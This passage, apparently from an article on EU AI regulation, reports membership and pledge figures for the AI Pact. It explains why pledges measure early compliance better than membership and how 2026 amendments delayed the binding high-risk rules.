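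According to the later profile, the Pact had more than 3,200 members when Moltzau left the office, and more than 230 organisations had made pledges. The number of pledges is the better measure of early compliance because joining the network commits an organisation to very little, though even a pledge shows only what a company promised. The 2026 amendments lengthened the wait for binding rules. A company that promised in September 2024 to identify its high-risk systems made that promise nearly two years before the original deadline for most of them, and more than three years before the current one.
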